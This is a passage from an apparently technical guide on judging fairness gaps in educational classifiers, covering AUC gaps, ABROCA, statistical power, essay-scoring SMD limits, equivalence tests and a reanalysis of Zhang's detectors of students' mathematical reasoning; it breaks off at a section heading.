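Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, simulated a model that was equally good for two groups by design. They drew the negatives' scores from one normal distribution and the positives' scores from a higher one, and used the same two distributions for both groups. In one set of simulations, 1,000 cases were divided into a small group of between 10 and 400 and a large group containing the rest. The researchers repeated each combination of settings 100 times and reported the middle 90% of the AUC gaps (small group minus large group). For a small group of 10, the results included:

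| True AUC in both groups | Positive rate in both groups | Middle 90% of gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | −0.339 to 0.121 |
| 0.6 | 10% | −0.561 to 0.404 |
| 0.6 | 40% | −0.232 to 0.286 |

The first range is lopsided because a group of 10 with a positive rate of 10% has only one positive. In about six samples out of ten, that positive outscores all nine negatives, which gives the group an AUC of 1. That is the maximum, so the small group can appear better by only about 0.1. But if four negatives happen to outscore the positive, the AUC falls to 0.56, and the model appears to fail badly for the small group.

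The ranges narrowed as the small group grew. For the settings in the first row, the same normal distributions imply a range of roughly −0.09 to 0.09 for a group of 100 and −0.05 to 0.05 for a group of 400. Choi and colleagues note that education researchers have nevertheless drawn conclusions from very small gaps. The 2022 study of detectors on a mathematics platform had only 18 Hispanic students among its 72, but it described one detector as "somewhat" better for Hispanic students than for white students, based on AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80.

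The researchers also tested a model that predicted whether 3,630 university students would graduate or drop out. Its AUC was 0.722 for women and 0.690 for men, a gap of 0.032. Using 10,000 bootstrap samples, they calculated a 95% interval of −0.004 to 0.069 for the gap.

That interval is probably too narrow. The test set contained 30% of the students, about 1,090, but each bootstrap sample contained 3,630. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a margin of ±0.036 for all 3,630 students, which matches the published interval, and ±0.066 for the test set alone. An interval based on the test set would run from about −0.03 to 0.10. Both intervals include 0, but the wider one also includes a gap three times as large as the one measured.

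Choi and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting intervals instead of p-values, because readers often take a p-value above 0.05 as evidence that there is no gap. An interval shows how large a gap is still consistent with the data. They also recommend the bootstrap when researchers cannot collect more cases from a small group, partly because collecting more data on marginalised students can threaten their privacy. Although the bootstrap can show that a result is uncertain, it cannot make the result more certain, because it only reuses the cases already in the sample.

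In very small groups, the bootstrap may not show the uncertainty. In the simulated group of 10 with one positive, about 35% of ordinary bootstrap samples would omit the positive and have no AUC. If the positive outscores every negative, all the remaining samples have an AUC of exactly 1, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. DeLong's method cannot give a standard error for this group because it needs at least two positives to calculate a variance. If a group has two or more positives and they all outscore every negative, the method gives a standard error of 0. With five positives, the bootstrap is usable but still understates the part of the variance that comes from the positives by about 20% on average. When a group has a handful of positives, a developer should report the counts and call the result inconclusive.

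### The area between two curves

When the groups' ROC curves cross, the AUC gap can be small or zero even though the detector performs differently on the two groups. Suppose that in the complex group, half the positives score above every negative, and the other half are mixed evenly among the negatives. In the simple group, half the negatives score below every positive, and the other half are mixed evenly among the positives. Both groups have an AUC of 0.75, so the gap is 0. But with a strict threshold, the detector can find half the positives in the complex group without any false alarms, while finding half the positives in the simple group means wrongly flagging a quarter of the negatives. With a lenient threshold, the detector does better on the simple group, where it can find every positive by flagging half the negatives. To find every positive in the complex group, it would have to flag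 nearly every text.

Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, introduced a measure that detects such differences. They called it ABROCA, for Absolute Between-ROC Area:

$$\text{ABROCA} = \int_0^1 \left| \text{ROC}_1(t) - \text{ROC}_2(t) \right| dt$$

Here $\text{ROC}_1(t)$ and $\text{ROC}_2(t)$ are the two groups' true positive rates at a false positive rate of $t$. The AUC gap is the area between the curves where the first is higher, minus the area between them where the second is higher. ABROCA adds the two areas, so they cannot cancel out. In the example, each area is 0.083, and ABROCA is 0.167. Like the AUC gap, ABROCA does not detect a shift that raises all of one group's scores equally, because it compares the curves at equal false positive rates, not equal thresholds.

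ABROCA can never be negative or smaller than the size of the AUC gap, so random differences between the curves add to it instead of averaging out. Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two equally large groups with identical true curves and a true AUC of 0.8. The true ABROCA was 0, but the median result was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 cases, the range containing 95% of the results started at 0.03. An ABROCA of 0.08 from 100 texts can therefore be a typical chance result rather than a sign of bias.

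The inflation was worse when one group was much smaller than the other or one label was much rarer. Gardner and colleagues compared models' performance for men and women in 44 online courses and found that ABROCA tended to be higher in courses with a very uneven gender balance. They suggested that unbalanced training data might be responsible, but chance could also explain part of the pattern, because the smaller gender's curve is noisier in such courses. Chance is unlikely to explain most of the average ABROCA values, which ranged from 0.018 to 0.035 across five models, because the courses averaged about 25,000 test students each.

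A researcher has to judge an ABROCA value against what chance would produce, not against 0. Borchers found that ABROCA follows none of the standard distributions he tried, so he proposed a permutation test in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*. The test repeatedly shuffles the group labels, recalculates ABROCA each time, and counts how often the shuffled value exceeds the real one.

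### How many texts a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will find a statistically significant gap when a true gap of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. With 91 texts in each group, 30 of them positive, and true AUCs of 0.85 and 0.75, the power is about 27%, so the developer would miss this real gap of 0.10 nearly three times out of four.

In Borchers's simulations, the ABROCA test needed about 1,000 test cases for 80% power to detect a true AUC difference of 0.1 when the two groups were the same size and half the cases were positive. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often required well over 2,000. When nine tenths of the cases belonged to one group or had the same label, power stayed low even with 2,000 cases. With both imbalances, 2,000 cases include only about 20 positives from the smaller group.

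An ordinary test of the AUC gap needs somewhat fewer texts. Hanley and McNeil calculated that distinguishing an AUC of 0.70 from one of 0.80 takes 158 positives and 158 negatives in each group, or 632 texts in all. Their figure is for a one-sided test, which needs fewer texts than a two-sided test because it checks for a gap in only one direction. Distinguishing 0.80 from 0.90 takes 440 texts, because AUCs vary less when they are close to 1. Distinguishing 0.70 from 0.75 takes 2,608, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of texts required.

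A median split keeps the groups equal in size, but a test still needs more texts when the behaviour is rare. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, a two-sided test needs about 600 texts to detect the difference between 0.85 and 0.75 with 80% power if half the texts are positive. It needs about 1,200 if a fifth are positive and 2,300 if a tenth are. Borchers suggests pooling data from several studies, since test sets in educational data mining rarely exceed 2,000 cases.

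### Many comparisons at once

Testing four detectors on three dimensions of complexity, as Zhang did, produces 12 gaps. If all the true gaps are 0 and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. Statistical programs do not necessarily correct for this, and Robin and colleagues remind users that theirs does not.

The simplest correction, known as Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so each of the 12 gaps counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0042. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even when the comparisons are related because they use the same texts. But it makes real gaps much harder to find. In the example with 91 texts per group, the power to detect a true gap of 0.10 would fall from 27% to about 6%.

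A permutation test can account for the relationships between the comparisons and is often less strict. The developer keeps each text's three complexity labels together, shuffles these sets among the texts, calculates all 12 gaps, and records only the largest. Repeating this shows how large the biggest gap tends to be by chance, and the developer compares the biggest real gap with that distribution. If students wrote several texts each, the shuffling must again account for that.

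Even if the largest gap is real, its measured size is probably too large, because a gap is more likely to be the largest when chance has increased it. If the true AUC is 0.80 in every group, so that every true gap is 0, the largest gap in 12 independent comparisons with 91 texts per group would have a median size of 0.14. Reporting only significant gaps also tends to overstate their size. In the example with a true gap of 0.10, a measured gap has to reach about 0.15 to be significant, and the significant gaps average about 0.19, nearly twice the true value.

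Shrinkage can correct the estimates by moving all measured gaps towards the average gap, and moving them further when the measurements are noisier. If true gaps average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each measured gap has a standard error of 0.075, the best estimate of a gap measured at 0.20 is only about 0.06. This estimate depends on how much true gaps vary, which we can estimate only roughly from 12 noisy measurements. Testing the largest gap again on new texts avoids that assumption, because the luck that made it the largest the first time will not affect the new result.

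## When a gap is large enough to matter

With enough test texts, almost any difference between two groups becomes statistically significant, even one too small to affect anyone. If each group had 200,000 texts, a true AUC gap of 0.005 would usually pass a significance test, although it might mean missing only one more positive in every hundred. Whether a gap matters depends on the decisions people make with the scores.

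### Cut-offs in use

There is no standard limit for an AUC gap. Choi and colleagues ask when a developer should act on one but don't propose a number. Borchers used a gap of 0.1 as a target in his power simulations. That is a convenient round figure, but the definition of the AUC doesn't make it the point where a gap starts to do harm.

Choi and colleagues also discuss a 2024 study by Zambrano and colleagues, who concluded that their models of student learning showed no particular bias because the largest AUC difference between groups was 0.033. This was the difference they observed, not a limit they had set beforehand, and Choi and colleagues object that the study did not estimate its uncertainty. The data included 831 white students but only 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students and four Native American students.

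Automated essay scoring has more settled rules. The usual measure is the standardized mean difference (SMD) between machine and human scores, which for a group is

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{group's average machine score} - \text{group's average human score}}{\text{standard deviation of human scores}}$$

The standard deviation normally comes from the whole sample. A value of −0.15 means that the machine marks the group's essays 15% of a standard deviation lower than people do. According to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), developers typically carry out or report no other comparison between groups.

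The limits come from the American testing organisation ETS, where Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed guidelines for machine scores that supplement human ones in high-stakes tests (*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, 2012). *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) lists three criteria from those guidelines that are still widely used. Agreement between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70 and less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans, and the SMD should be smaller than 0.15. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) gives 0.10 and 0.15 as common limits for a group's SMD, but treats them as checkpoints in a wider review rather than as pass marks.

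One argument for the 0.70 criterion is that a scoring model at that level accounts for roughly half of the variation in scores, since the square of 0.70 is 0.49. The criterion also matches a common minimum for agreement between human raters. The choice of half is still a convention. ETS bases the SMD limit on experience rather than a derivation, saying that testing organisations have used these or similar criteria productively and seem to have avoided serious problems.

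An SMD within the limit can still matter in a selective exam. Suppose a group's scores follow a normal distribution and the machine lowers them all by 0.15 standard deviations. If the pass mark is at the group's average, 44% pass instead of 50%. If the pass mark is one standard deviation above the average, 12.5% pass instead of 15.9%, so the group loses about a fifth of its passes.

Similar SMDs can also lead to different decisions. ETS describes a test in which two essay questions had SMDs of 0.12 and 0.145 for racial or ethnic groups, both between 0.10 and 0.15. The testing programme kept the first question because the group was small and a review found no substantive fairness problem. It dropped the second because the wording was potentially troublesome, the group's sample was large, and the question substantially affected many group members' reported scores. The review of the wording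 is a good reason to treat the questions differently. The first group's small size is a weaker reason, because it makes the SMD less certain but doesn't make a real difference any less harmful to the students in that group.

Texas uses the 0.15 limit for its state reading and writing tests, which produced 9.7 million written answers in spring 2024. A machine alone scored about 72% of them. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* applies the same limit to each student group as to all students together. Every question met it for every group, including students still learning English. On another criterion, exact agreement with human scores, one question failed for boys and one for English learners.

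An SMD compares only averages, so a machine that marks half of a group's essays too high and the other half too low can have an SMD of 0. The AUC has the opposite weakness because it does not change when all the scores shift by the same amount. A developer who applies the 0.15 rule to a detector still needs to check the AUC, for which the rule sets no limit.

### From an AUC gap to missed cases

An AUC gap is easier to judge as a number of missed positives. For normal scores with equal spread, the earlier formula for the AUC, solved for $d$, gives the distance in standard deviations between the averages of the positives and the negatives:

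$$d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.85)$ is the point on a standard normal distribution with 85% of the distribution below it. The true positive rate at a false positive rate of $f$ is then

$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\left(d - \Phi^{-1}(1-f)\right)$$

When the detector has an AUC of 0.85 on simple texts and 0.75 on complex ones, the positives' average score is 1.47 standard deviations above the negatives' on simple texts and 0.95 above on complex ones. Keeping the false positive rate at 10% requires a threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the negatives' average. The detector then finds $\Phi(1.47 - 1.28)$, or 57%, of the positives among the simple texts and $\Phi(0.95 - 1.28)$, or 37%, among the complex ones. With an AUC gap of 0.10, it therefore misses 20 more of every hundred positives on complex texts than on simple ones.

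With other thresholds, the same gap has a different cost:

| False positive rate in both groups | Found per 100 positives, AUC 0.85 | Found per 100 positives, AUC 0.75 | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 8 | 11 |
| 10% | 57 | 37 | 20 |
| 30% | 83 | 67 | 16 |
| 50% | 93 | 83 | 10 |

A gap matters most at moderate thresholds, because a detector with a very strict threshold finds few positives in either group, and one with a very lenient threshold finds most of them in both.

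The number of extra misses also depends on where the two AUCs lie. At a 10% false positive rate, a drop from 0.95 to 0.85 means 28 extra misses per hundred positives, while a drop from 0.65 to 0.55 means only 10. A fixed limit of 0.1 therefore allows the most extra misses for the best detectors. Even the gap of 0.033 is not always negligible, since a drop from 0.80 to 0.767 means about six extra misses per hundred.

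The share of texts that are positive determines how many students those percentages represent. Suppose each group has 1,000 texts and a false positive rate of 10%. If 5% of the texts in each group are positive, the detector finds 29 of the 50 positives in the simple group and 19 of the 50 in the complex group, a difference of 10. If 40% are positive, it finds 229 and 149 of the 400, a difference of 80. A flag on a complex text is also less likely to be correct. At the 5% positive rate, 16% of the flagged complex texts are true positives, compared with 23% of the flagged simple ones.

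These figures depend on the assumption that scores are normally distributed with equal spread. When a developer has the real scores, counting errors at the real threshold is better than converting the AUC. The conversion is most useful for planning a test and for reading studies that report only AUCs.

### Equal AUCs with unequal errors

The table assumes both groups have the same false positive rate, which usually requires a separate threshold for each. In practice, one threshold normally applies to everyone. If one group's scores run lower, the two groups can then have very different error rates even when their AUCs are equal.

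Suppose that the AUC is 0.80 in both groups, but the detector scores every complex text half a standard deviation lower than a comparable simple one. The developer sets the threshold so that 10% of the negatives among the simple texts are flagged:

| | AUC | False positive rate | Positives found per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple texts | 0.80 | 10% | 46 |
| Complex texts | 0.80 | 4% | 28 |

The detector misses 18 more positives per hundred among the complex texts than among the simple ones, nearly as many as with the AUC gap of 0.10, although here the AUC gap is 0. The cross-group AUC does reveal the problem, since complex positives outrank simple negatives only 69% of the time. So does the average equality gap of Borkan and colleagues, which is about −0.14. But in one of their simulations, none of their five measures showed a difference when a group's scores had the same average as everyone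 else's but were more spread out. Comparing the groups' error rates at the threshold in use is the most direct check.

A group can have the better AUC and the worse error rate. The dropout model that Choi and colleagues tested had a higher AUC for women than for men. It predicted graduation, so a false positive was a student who dropped out but was wrongly predicted to graduate. The false positive rate was 67.9% among women who dropped out and 61.6% among men who did. A university using those predictions to offer support would have overlooked a larger share of the women who needed it than of the men. The difference of 6.3 percentage points has a 95% interval from −2.8 to 15.3, so chance could explain it, but the AUCs alone would not have shown it. Choi and colleagues recommend using at least two measures of performance.

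Language models that mark essays can also give lower scores to some groups of writers. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a language model to mark 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 first languages. Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages.

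Part of that difference may reflect real differences in essay quality. The medium band covers human scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and 61% of the German speakers' essays were in the high band, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers'. The German speakers' medium essays were therefore probably nearer the top of the band. Errors by the human raters have a similar effect, because when two essays have the same rating, the one from the stronger group is likely to be somewhat better. For this reason, ETS suggests comparing essays with the same true score, which is the average score that many trained raters would give. Researchers have to estimate it statistically.

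### Calibration in each group

A detector can be well calibrated on the whole test set and badly calibrated in both groups if its scores are too high in one and too low in the other. In the example with equal AUCs, suppose both groups have the same positive rate. At the score where half of the simple texts are positive, 64% of the complex texts are positive. A teacher who reads that score as "fifty-fifty" will underestimate the students who wrote the complex texts.

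To check calibration, a developer can sort each group's texts into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of its texts that are positive. A group of 91 texts is too small for more than two or three bands. A simpler check compares the group's average score with its positive rate, but this is also imprecise. If 30 of the 91 texts are positive, the positive rate has a standard error of about five percentage points. Both checks require scores that are meant as probabilities.

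A detector can be well calibrated in both groups and still have different error rates. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.80 in each group, but 20% of the simple texts and 40% of the complex texts are positive. With a threshold of 0.5, it finds 28% of the positives among the simple texts and 60% among the complex ones. Where the behaviour is rarer, the same evidence should produce a lower score, so more of the positives fall below the threshold. Changing the scores to equalise the error rates would spoil the calibration. When positive rates differ, a developer generally has to decide whether calibration or equal error rates matter more for the intended use. Calibration matters more if teachers read the scores as probabilities, and equal error rates matter more if a threshold triggers an action.

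### Choosing the smallest gap that matters

A limit on the AUC gap is defensible if it is derived from the decision the classifier supports. Suppose a detector looks for a misconception in students' explanations so that a teacher can follow up. The teacher has little time for false alarms, so the school wants a false positive rate of 10%. It decides the detector may miss at most 10 more misconceptions per hundred in complex writing than in simple writing. With an AUC of 0.85 on simple writing, the detector finds 57 per hundred there, so it has to find at least 47 per hundred in complex writing. That requires an AUC of about 0.805, so the largest acceptable gap is 0.045.

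If the detector only triggered an optional hint, the school might accept 20 extra misses, which would raise the limit to 0.10. The school has to decide how many misses are acceptable by judging the harm they would cause, and teachers can discuss ten overlooked students far more easily than an AUC gap of 0.045. A shared threshold can cause unequal errors even without an AUC gap, so the school should also apply its limit directly to the difference in miss rates and set another limit for false alarms.

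ETS recommends stricter limits when a test has serious consequences and when the machine's score makes up a large part of the final result. A larger gap is acceptable for a detector that contributes one of thirty marks than for one whose output alone determines who gets extra teaching. ETS also advises everyone with an interest in the result to agree on the limits before the evaluation, so that nobody chooses them to suit the outcome.

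Casabianca and colleagues ran an experiment to look for a cut-off for a measure of how well machine scores predict the true human score, because no accepted one existed. Using data from 11,532 students who took an English test, they deliberately made the machine scores for one question worse in several ways, such as adding random error or shifting the average. They recalculated the students' final scores each time to see how much they changed. The question was worth 2 of 43 points, and they repeated the analysis with shorter versions of the test, in which it counted for more. A developer could do the same with a detector by adding noise to its scores for complex texts until the number of changed decisions became unacceptable, then using the AUC gap at that point as the limit.

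### Showing that a gap is small

A non-significant result does not show that a gap is small. In the example with 91 texts in each group, the gap of 0.10 was not significant, but its interval reached 0.25. Small groups are the most likely to produce such results, so a developer who relies on significance is most likely to approve a detector for the groups of students with the least data.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the limit, and the data have to show otherwise:

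1. Choose the limit in advance, for example 0.05.
2. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap.
3. If the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05, conclude that the gap is smaller than the limit.

The procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one against each end of the range. Each test has a 5% chance of a false conclusion, which is why the interval is 90% and not 95%. A school that worries only about worse performance on complex writing can test against only the upper end.

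The dropout model's AUC gap is 0.032, and a 90% interval based on the size of the test set runs from about −0.02 to 0.09. The data therefore support the claim that the gap is smaller than 0.10, but not that it is smaller than 0.05.

Equivalence tests need many texts. If both groups have a true AUC of 0.80 and a third of the texts are positive, a developer needs about 880 texts in total for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 0.10, and about 3,500 for the same chance of showing that it is below 0.05. With 91 texts in each group, the 90% interval extends about 0.12 on either side of the measured gap, so even a measured gap of 0 could not show that the true gap is below 0.10.

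### Four outcomes

Comparing the confidence interval with the limit leads to one of four conclusions. The examples use a limit of 0.05 and 95% intervals. These intervals are slightly stricter than the equivalence test requires, but they can also show whether the gap differs from 0.

| Outcome | Position of the interval | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly large | Entirely beyond the limit | 0.08 to 0.20 | Repair the detector or restrict its use |
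| Clearly small | Within the limit on both sides, and includes 0 | −0.02 to 0.04 | Use it for both groups, if error rates and calibration also pass |
| Real but small | Within the limit, but excludes 0 | 0.01 to 0.04 | Report the gap and check it again when the students or the use change |
| Undecided | Crosses the limit | −0.05 to 0.25 | Collect more texts |

An interval from 0.02 to 0.12 is also undecided. The gap is statistically significant, but it could be smaller or larger than the limit. The same table applies to differences in miss rates. If the dropout model's limit were 10 percentage points, its interval from −2.8 to 15.3 would be undecided.

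If a school has to act before it can collect more texts, the upper end of the interval is a better guide than the measured gap. If a true gap of 0.25 would be tolerable for an optional hint, the school can offer the hint while it gathers more data. A teacher should read the texts if that gap would not be tolerable for a grade.

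## A worked case: four detectors of students' mathematical reasoning

Zhang tested four detectors on simple and complex writing by middle-school students and published the AUC for every group, so other researchers can check the conclusions even without the students' texts.

### The records and the detectors

The students used CueThink, an online platform that takes them through a mathematics problem in four phases. They first type what they notice, what they wonder and an estimate of the answer. Next they choose strategies and write a plan, then record a video of their solution, and finally review their answer. Zhang used the typed responses from 182 records, each covering one student's work on one of 24 problems.

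Zhang gives the number of students as 79. The data come from an earlier study, *Using Machine Learning to Detect SMART Model Cognitive Operations in Mathematical Problem-Solving* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2022), in which 79 students produced 349 records, many of them incomplete. The 182 complete records came from 72 students, who contributed between one and four each. All were in grades 6 and 7 at one suburban school in the southwestern United States.

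Each record is a series of short responses, 13.6 on average, rather than a continuous text. The longest response in the planning phase averages 30 words, and a typical response in the review phase has four or five. Zhang joined all the responses in a record before turning them into an embedding. If the complexity scores also come from the joined text, a record's cohesion score depends partly on whether the response to one question connects to the response to another.

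Two researchers labelled the records for signs of self-regulated learning. The 2022 study reports how well they agreed and how common each behaviour was:

| Behaviour | What the student does | Agreement (kappa) | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical representation | Describes the problem's numbers and shows some understanding of their role | 0.83 | 64% |
| Contextual representation | Mentions the setting, characters or situation in the problem | 0.63 | 77% |
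| Outcome orientation | Gives only a numerical estimate of the answer, with no process | 0.78 | 72% |
| Data transformation | Changes the form of the information, for example by writing an equation | 0.74 | 73% |

A fifth behaviour, setting out a step-by-step plan, appeared in only 14 records, too few to build a detector.

For each of the other four, Zhang trained a neural network with one hidden layer on embeddings from an OpenAI model. The AUCs, averaged over ten folds, were 0.918 for numerical representation, 0.801 for contextual representation, 0.772 for outcome orientation and 0.783 for data transformation. The 2022 detectors of the same behaviours used 100 hand-designed features, such as word counts, and had AUCs of 0.894, 0.813, 0.761 and 0.815, so embeddings did not clearly improve performance. The new detectors' AUCs varied a lot from fold to fold, with standard deviations between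 0.075 and 0.145.

### Zhang's results and explanations

Zhang split the records at the median three times, once by the Maas index of vocabulary and once each by the Coh-Metrix scores for syntactic simplicity and deep cohesion. "Low" and "high" in the table refer to the score itself, so high syntactic simplicity means simple sentences:

| Detector | Maas, low | Maas, high | Simplicity, low | Simplicity, high | Cohesion, low | Cohesion, high |
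|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical representation | 0.876 | 0.926 | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.845 | 0.955 |
| Contextual representation | 0.710 | 0.799 | 0.851 | 0.739 | 0.813 | 0.652 |
| Outcome orientation | 0.721 | 0.758 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 0.707 |
| Data transformation | 0.718 | 0.754 | 0.683 | 0.815 | 0.690 | 0.706 |

Zhang calls a gap noticeable if it is "greater than one", but two AUCs cannot differ by more than one. Zhang evidently meant 0.1, because the four gaps singled out are the only ones above that value. They are 0.161 for contextual representation split by cohesion, 0.132 for data transformation split by syntax, 0.112 for contextual representation split by syntax, and 0.110 for numerical representation split by cohesion. The next largest gap is 0.089, so any limit between 0.089 and 0.110 would give the same four.

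Zhang concludes that all four detectors performed comparably on lexically simple and complex writing, but that syntax and cohesion affected some of them. The detector of contextual representation did better on complex sentences and less cohesive text. The detector of data transformation did better on simple sentences, and the detector of numerical representation did better on cohesive text.

For syntax, Zhang suggests that students who transform data usually write an equation, and that the words around an equation tend to be simple. This would explain why positives are more common among simple records, but the AUC within a group does not depend on how common positives are. To explain the gap in AUC, equations would also have to be harder to recognise among complex sentences. For cohesion, Zhang suggests that showing how numbers are used requires connected statements, while a student can mention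 contextual details without connecting them. This is plausible, but Zhang proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it.

Zhang attributes the small lexical gaps to students' vocabulary being more uniform than their syntax or cohesion, citing a standard deviation of 0.03 for the Maas values, compared with 26 for syntactic simplicity and 40 for deep cohesion. These figures cannot be compared directly, because the Coh-Metrix scores run from 0 to 100, while the Maas values of ordinary texts are all close to 0. As a percentage of the mean, the standard deviation is about 100% for Maas, 71% for deep cohesion and 38% for syntactic simplicity. By that measure, vocabulary varied the most, although one or two extreme records could be responsible.

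The cohesion scores have an average of 56 and a standard deviation of 40, which is close to the largest possible for that average on this scale, so most records must score near one end or the other. A median split by cohesion therefore probably compares two quite different kinds of record, such as those with a few causal connectives and those with none.

### The reversed vocabulary scale

Zhang prints the lexical measure as

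$$\frac{\log(\text{types}) - \log(\text{tokens})}{\log_2(\text{tokens})}$$

and states that a higher value means more varied vocabulary. A text cannot have more types than tokens, so this formula can never give a positive value. Yet the reported values run from 0 to 0.34.

The usual Maas index, in which a high value means less variety, subtracts in the opposite order and divides by the square of the logarithm. The "log₂" may well be a misprint for "log²", since Treffers-Daller (2013), in *Measuring lexical diversity among L2 learners of French*, writes the denominator nearly the same way.

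If the reported values are ordinary Maas values, or if Zhang used the printed formula and dropped the minus sign, then the labels are reversed and Zhang's "high complexity" group contains the more repetitive writing. This would not affect the claim that the detectors performed comparably, but it would change which students they work better for. All four detectors had a higher AUC in the high-Maas group, by between 0.036 and 0.089. Under Zhang's labels, this suggests that the detectors work slightly better for students with varied vocabularies, but if the labels are reversed, they work slightly better for students who repeat words more often. A school worried about students with small vocabularies would then draw the opposite conclusion.

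The pattern is weak evidence either way. Four gaps would all go in the same direction one time in eight by chance, and more often when all four detectors are applied to the same records.

### Halves that score below the whole

In six of the 12 splits, both halves have a lower AUC than the detector has overall. The mean of the two halves' AUCs is below the overall AUC in all 12 splits, by about 0.04 on average. The difference is largest for the data transformation detector split by cohesion, where the halves have AUCs of 0.690 and 0.706 and the overall AUC is 0.783.

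One possible reason is that the overall AUC includes pairs of records from different halves. If both halves had the same positive rate, about half of all pairs would be like this, and their AUC would have to average 0.87 for the overall AUC to reach 0.783. A detector could not produce that just by scoring one half higher, because with equal positive rates such a shift lowers the overall AUC. The positive rates would also have to differ. If scores follow normal distributions, positive rates of 90% in one half and 56% in the other would be enough, provided that scores in the first half were about 1.2 standard deviations higher. This difference is large but not absurd, since longer records have more room for both connectives and equations, and the 2022 detector of data transformation gave higher scores to records with longer plans.

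The other possible reason is how the folds were handled. Zhang averaged the overall AUCs over ten folds but does not explain how the AUCs for the halves were calculated. In the 2022 study, Zhang and colleagues pooled the scores from all folds before calculating each group's AUC. If Zhang did the same for the halves, their AUCs are not directly comparable with the overall averages.

Pooling can lower an AUC because each fold's model has its own scale. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* explains one reason the scales differ. When a fold happens to contain many positives, fewer are left for training, and the resulting model tends to score that fold too low. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) cites experiments in which pooled AUCs were much too low. Averaging the AUCs of the separate folds removed that bias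 but gave unstable results on small datasets.

The size of the effect depends on how evenly the positives are spread across folds. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of eye movements, balanced the positives across folds and found that the two methods differed by a median of only 0.002 and by at most 0.051. With unbalanced folds and shuffled labels, the pooled AUC on one task averaged 0.41 instead of the expected 0.50.

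The 2022 detectors provide a more direct comparison because they scored the same 182 records. Pooling lowered the AUC for outcome orientation from 0.78 to 0.75, raised it for data transformation from 0.82 to 0.86, and made almost no difference to the other two. Pooling alone therefore seems unlikely to explain a shortfall in all 12 splits. Zhang's paper does not include the pooled overall AUC and cross-group AUCs that would have settled how much each reason contributes.

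This kind of uncertainty is common. Forman and Scholz found in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* that papers and software packages calculate cross-validated AUCs in incompatible ways, usually without discussing the details. If Zhang used the same method for both halves, the problem affects Zhang's gaps less than it affects comparisons with the overall AUC.

### How uncertain the gaps are

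Zhang reports no confidence intervals or significance tests for the gaps, but Hanley and McNeil's formula can supply them, given the numbers of positives and negatives. The positive rates from 2022 give those numbers for the whole set. Zhang does not report them for each half, so the intervals below assume equal halves with the same positive rate. For contextual representation, each half would then have about 70 positives and 21 negatives. With so few negatives, moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower a half's AUC by almost 0.05.

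Each cell shows the AUC in the high-scoring half minus the AUC in the low-scoring half, with a 95% interval:

| Detector | Maas | Syntactic simplicity | Deep cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical representation | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.08) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) |
| Contextual representation | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.24) | −0.11 (−0.25 to 0.02) | −0.16 (−0.32 to −0.01) |
| Outcome orientation | 0.04 (−0.11 to 0.18) | 0.05 (−0.10 to 0.19) | −0.04 (−0.19 to 0.11) |
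| Data transformation | 0.04 (−0.11 to 0.19) | 0.13 (−0.01 to 0.28) | 0.02 (−0.14 to 0.18) |

Only two of the 12 intervals exclude 0, both for cohesion. The stronger result is for numerical representation (p = 0.014), although its gap is the smallest of the four that Zhang highlights. That detector has high AUCs, which vary less from sample to sample, and its records are more evenly split between positives and negatives. The largest gap, for contextual representation, has a p-value of 0.04.

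Neither result is significant after correcting for 12 comparisons, which would require a p-value below 0.0042. If there were no true gaps and the tests were independent, two or more of the 12 p-values would fall below 0.05 about 12% of the time. Taken together, the gaps are somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. Dividing each gap by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them up gives 19.7. Chance alone would give 12 on average, and a total this high about 7% of the time. A real difference may well exist somewhere in the table, but the data cannot show which detector or kind of complexity is responsible.

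The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 182 records as if each came from a different student. If most of a student's records fall in the same half, the true standard errors are larger. If they were 25% larger, both of the remaining intervals would include 0. Resampling students would give better intervals, but it requires the individual scores.

The same uncertainty applies to the gaps that Zhang did not highlight. For contextual representation, the lexical gap could be as large as 0.24, so the evidence does not show that the two groups' performance is comparable. With this many records, a test would detect a true difference between AUCs of 0.85 and 0.75 only about a third of the time.

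### The earlier check by gender and race

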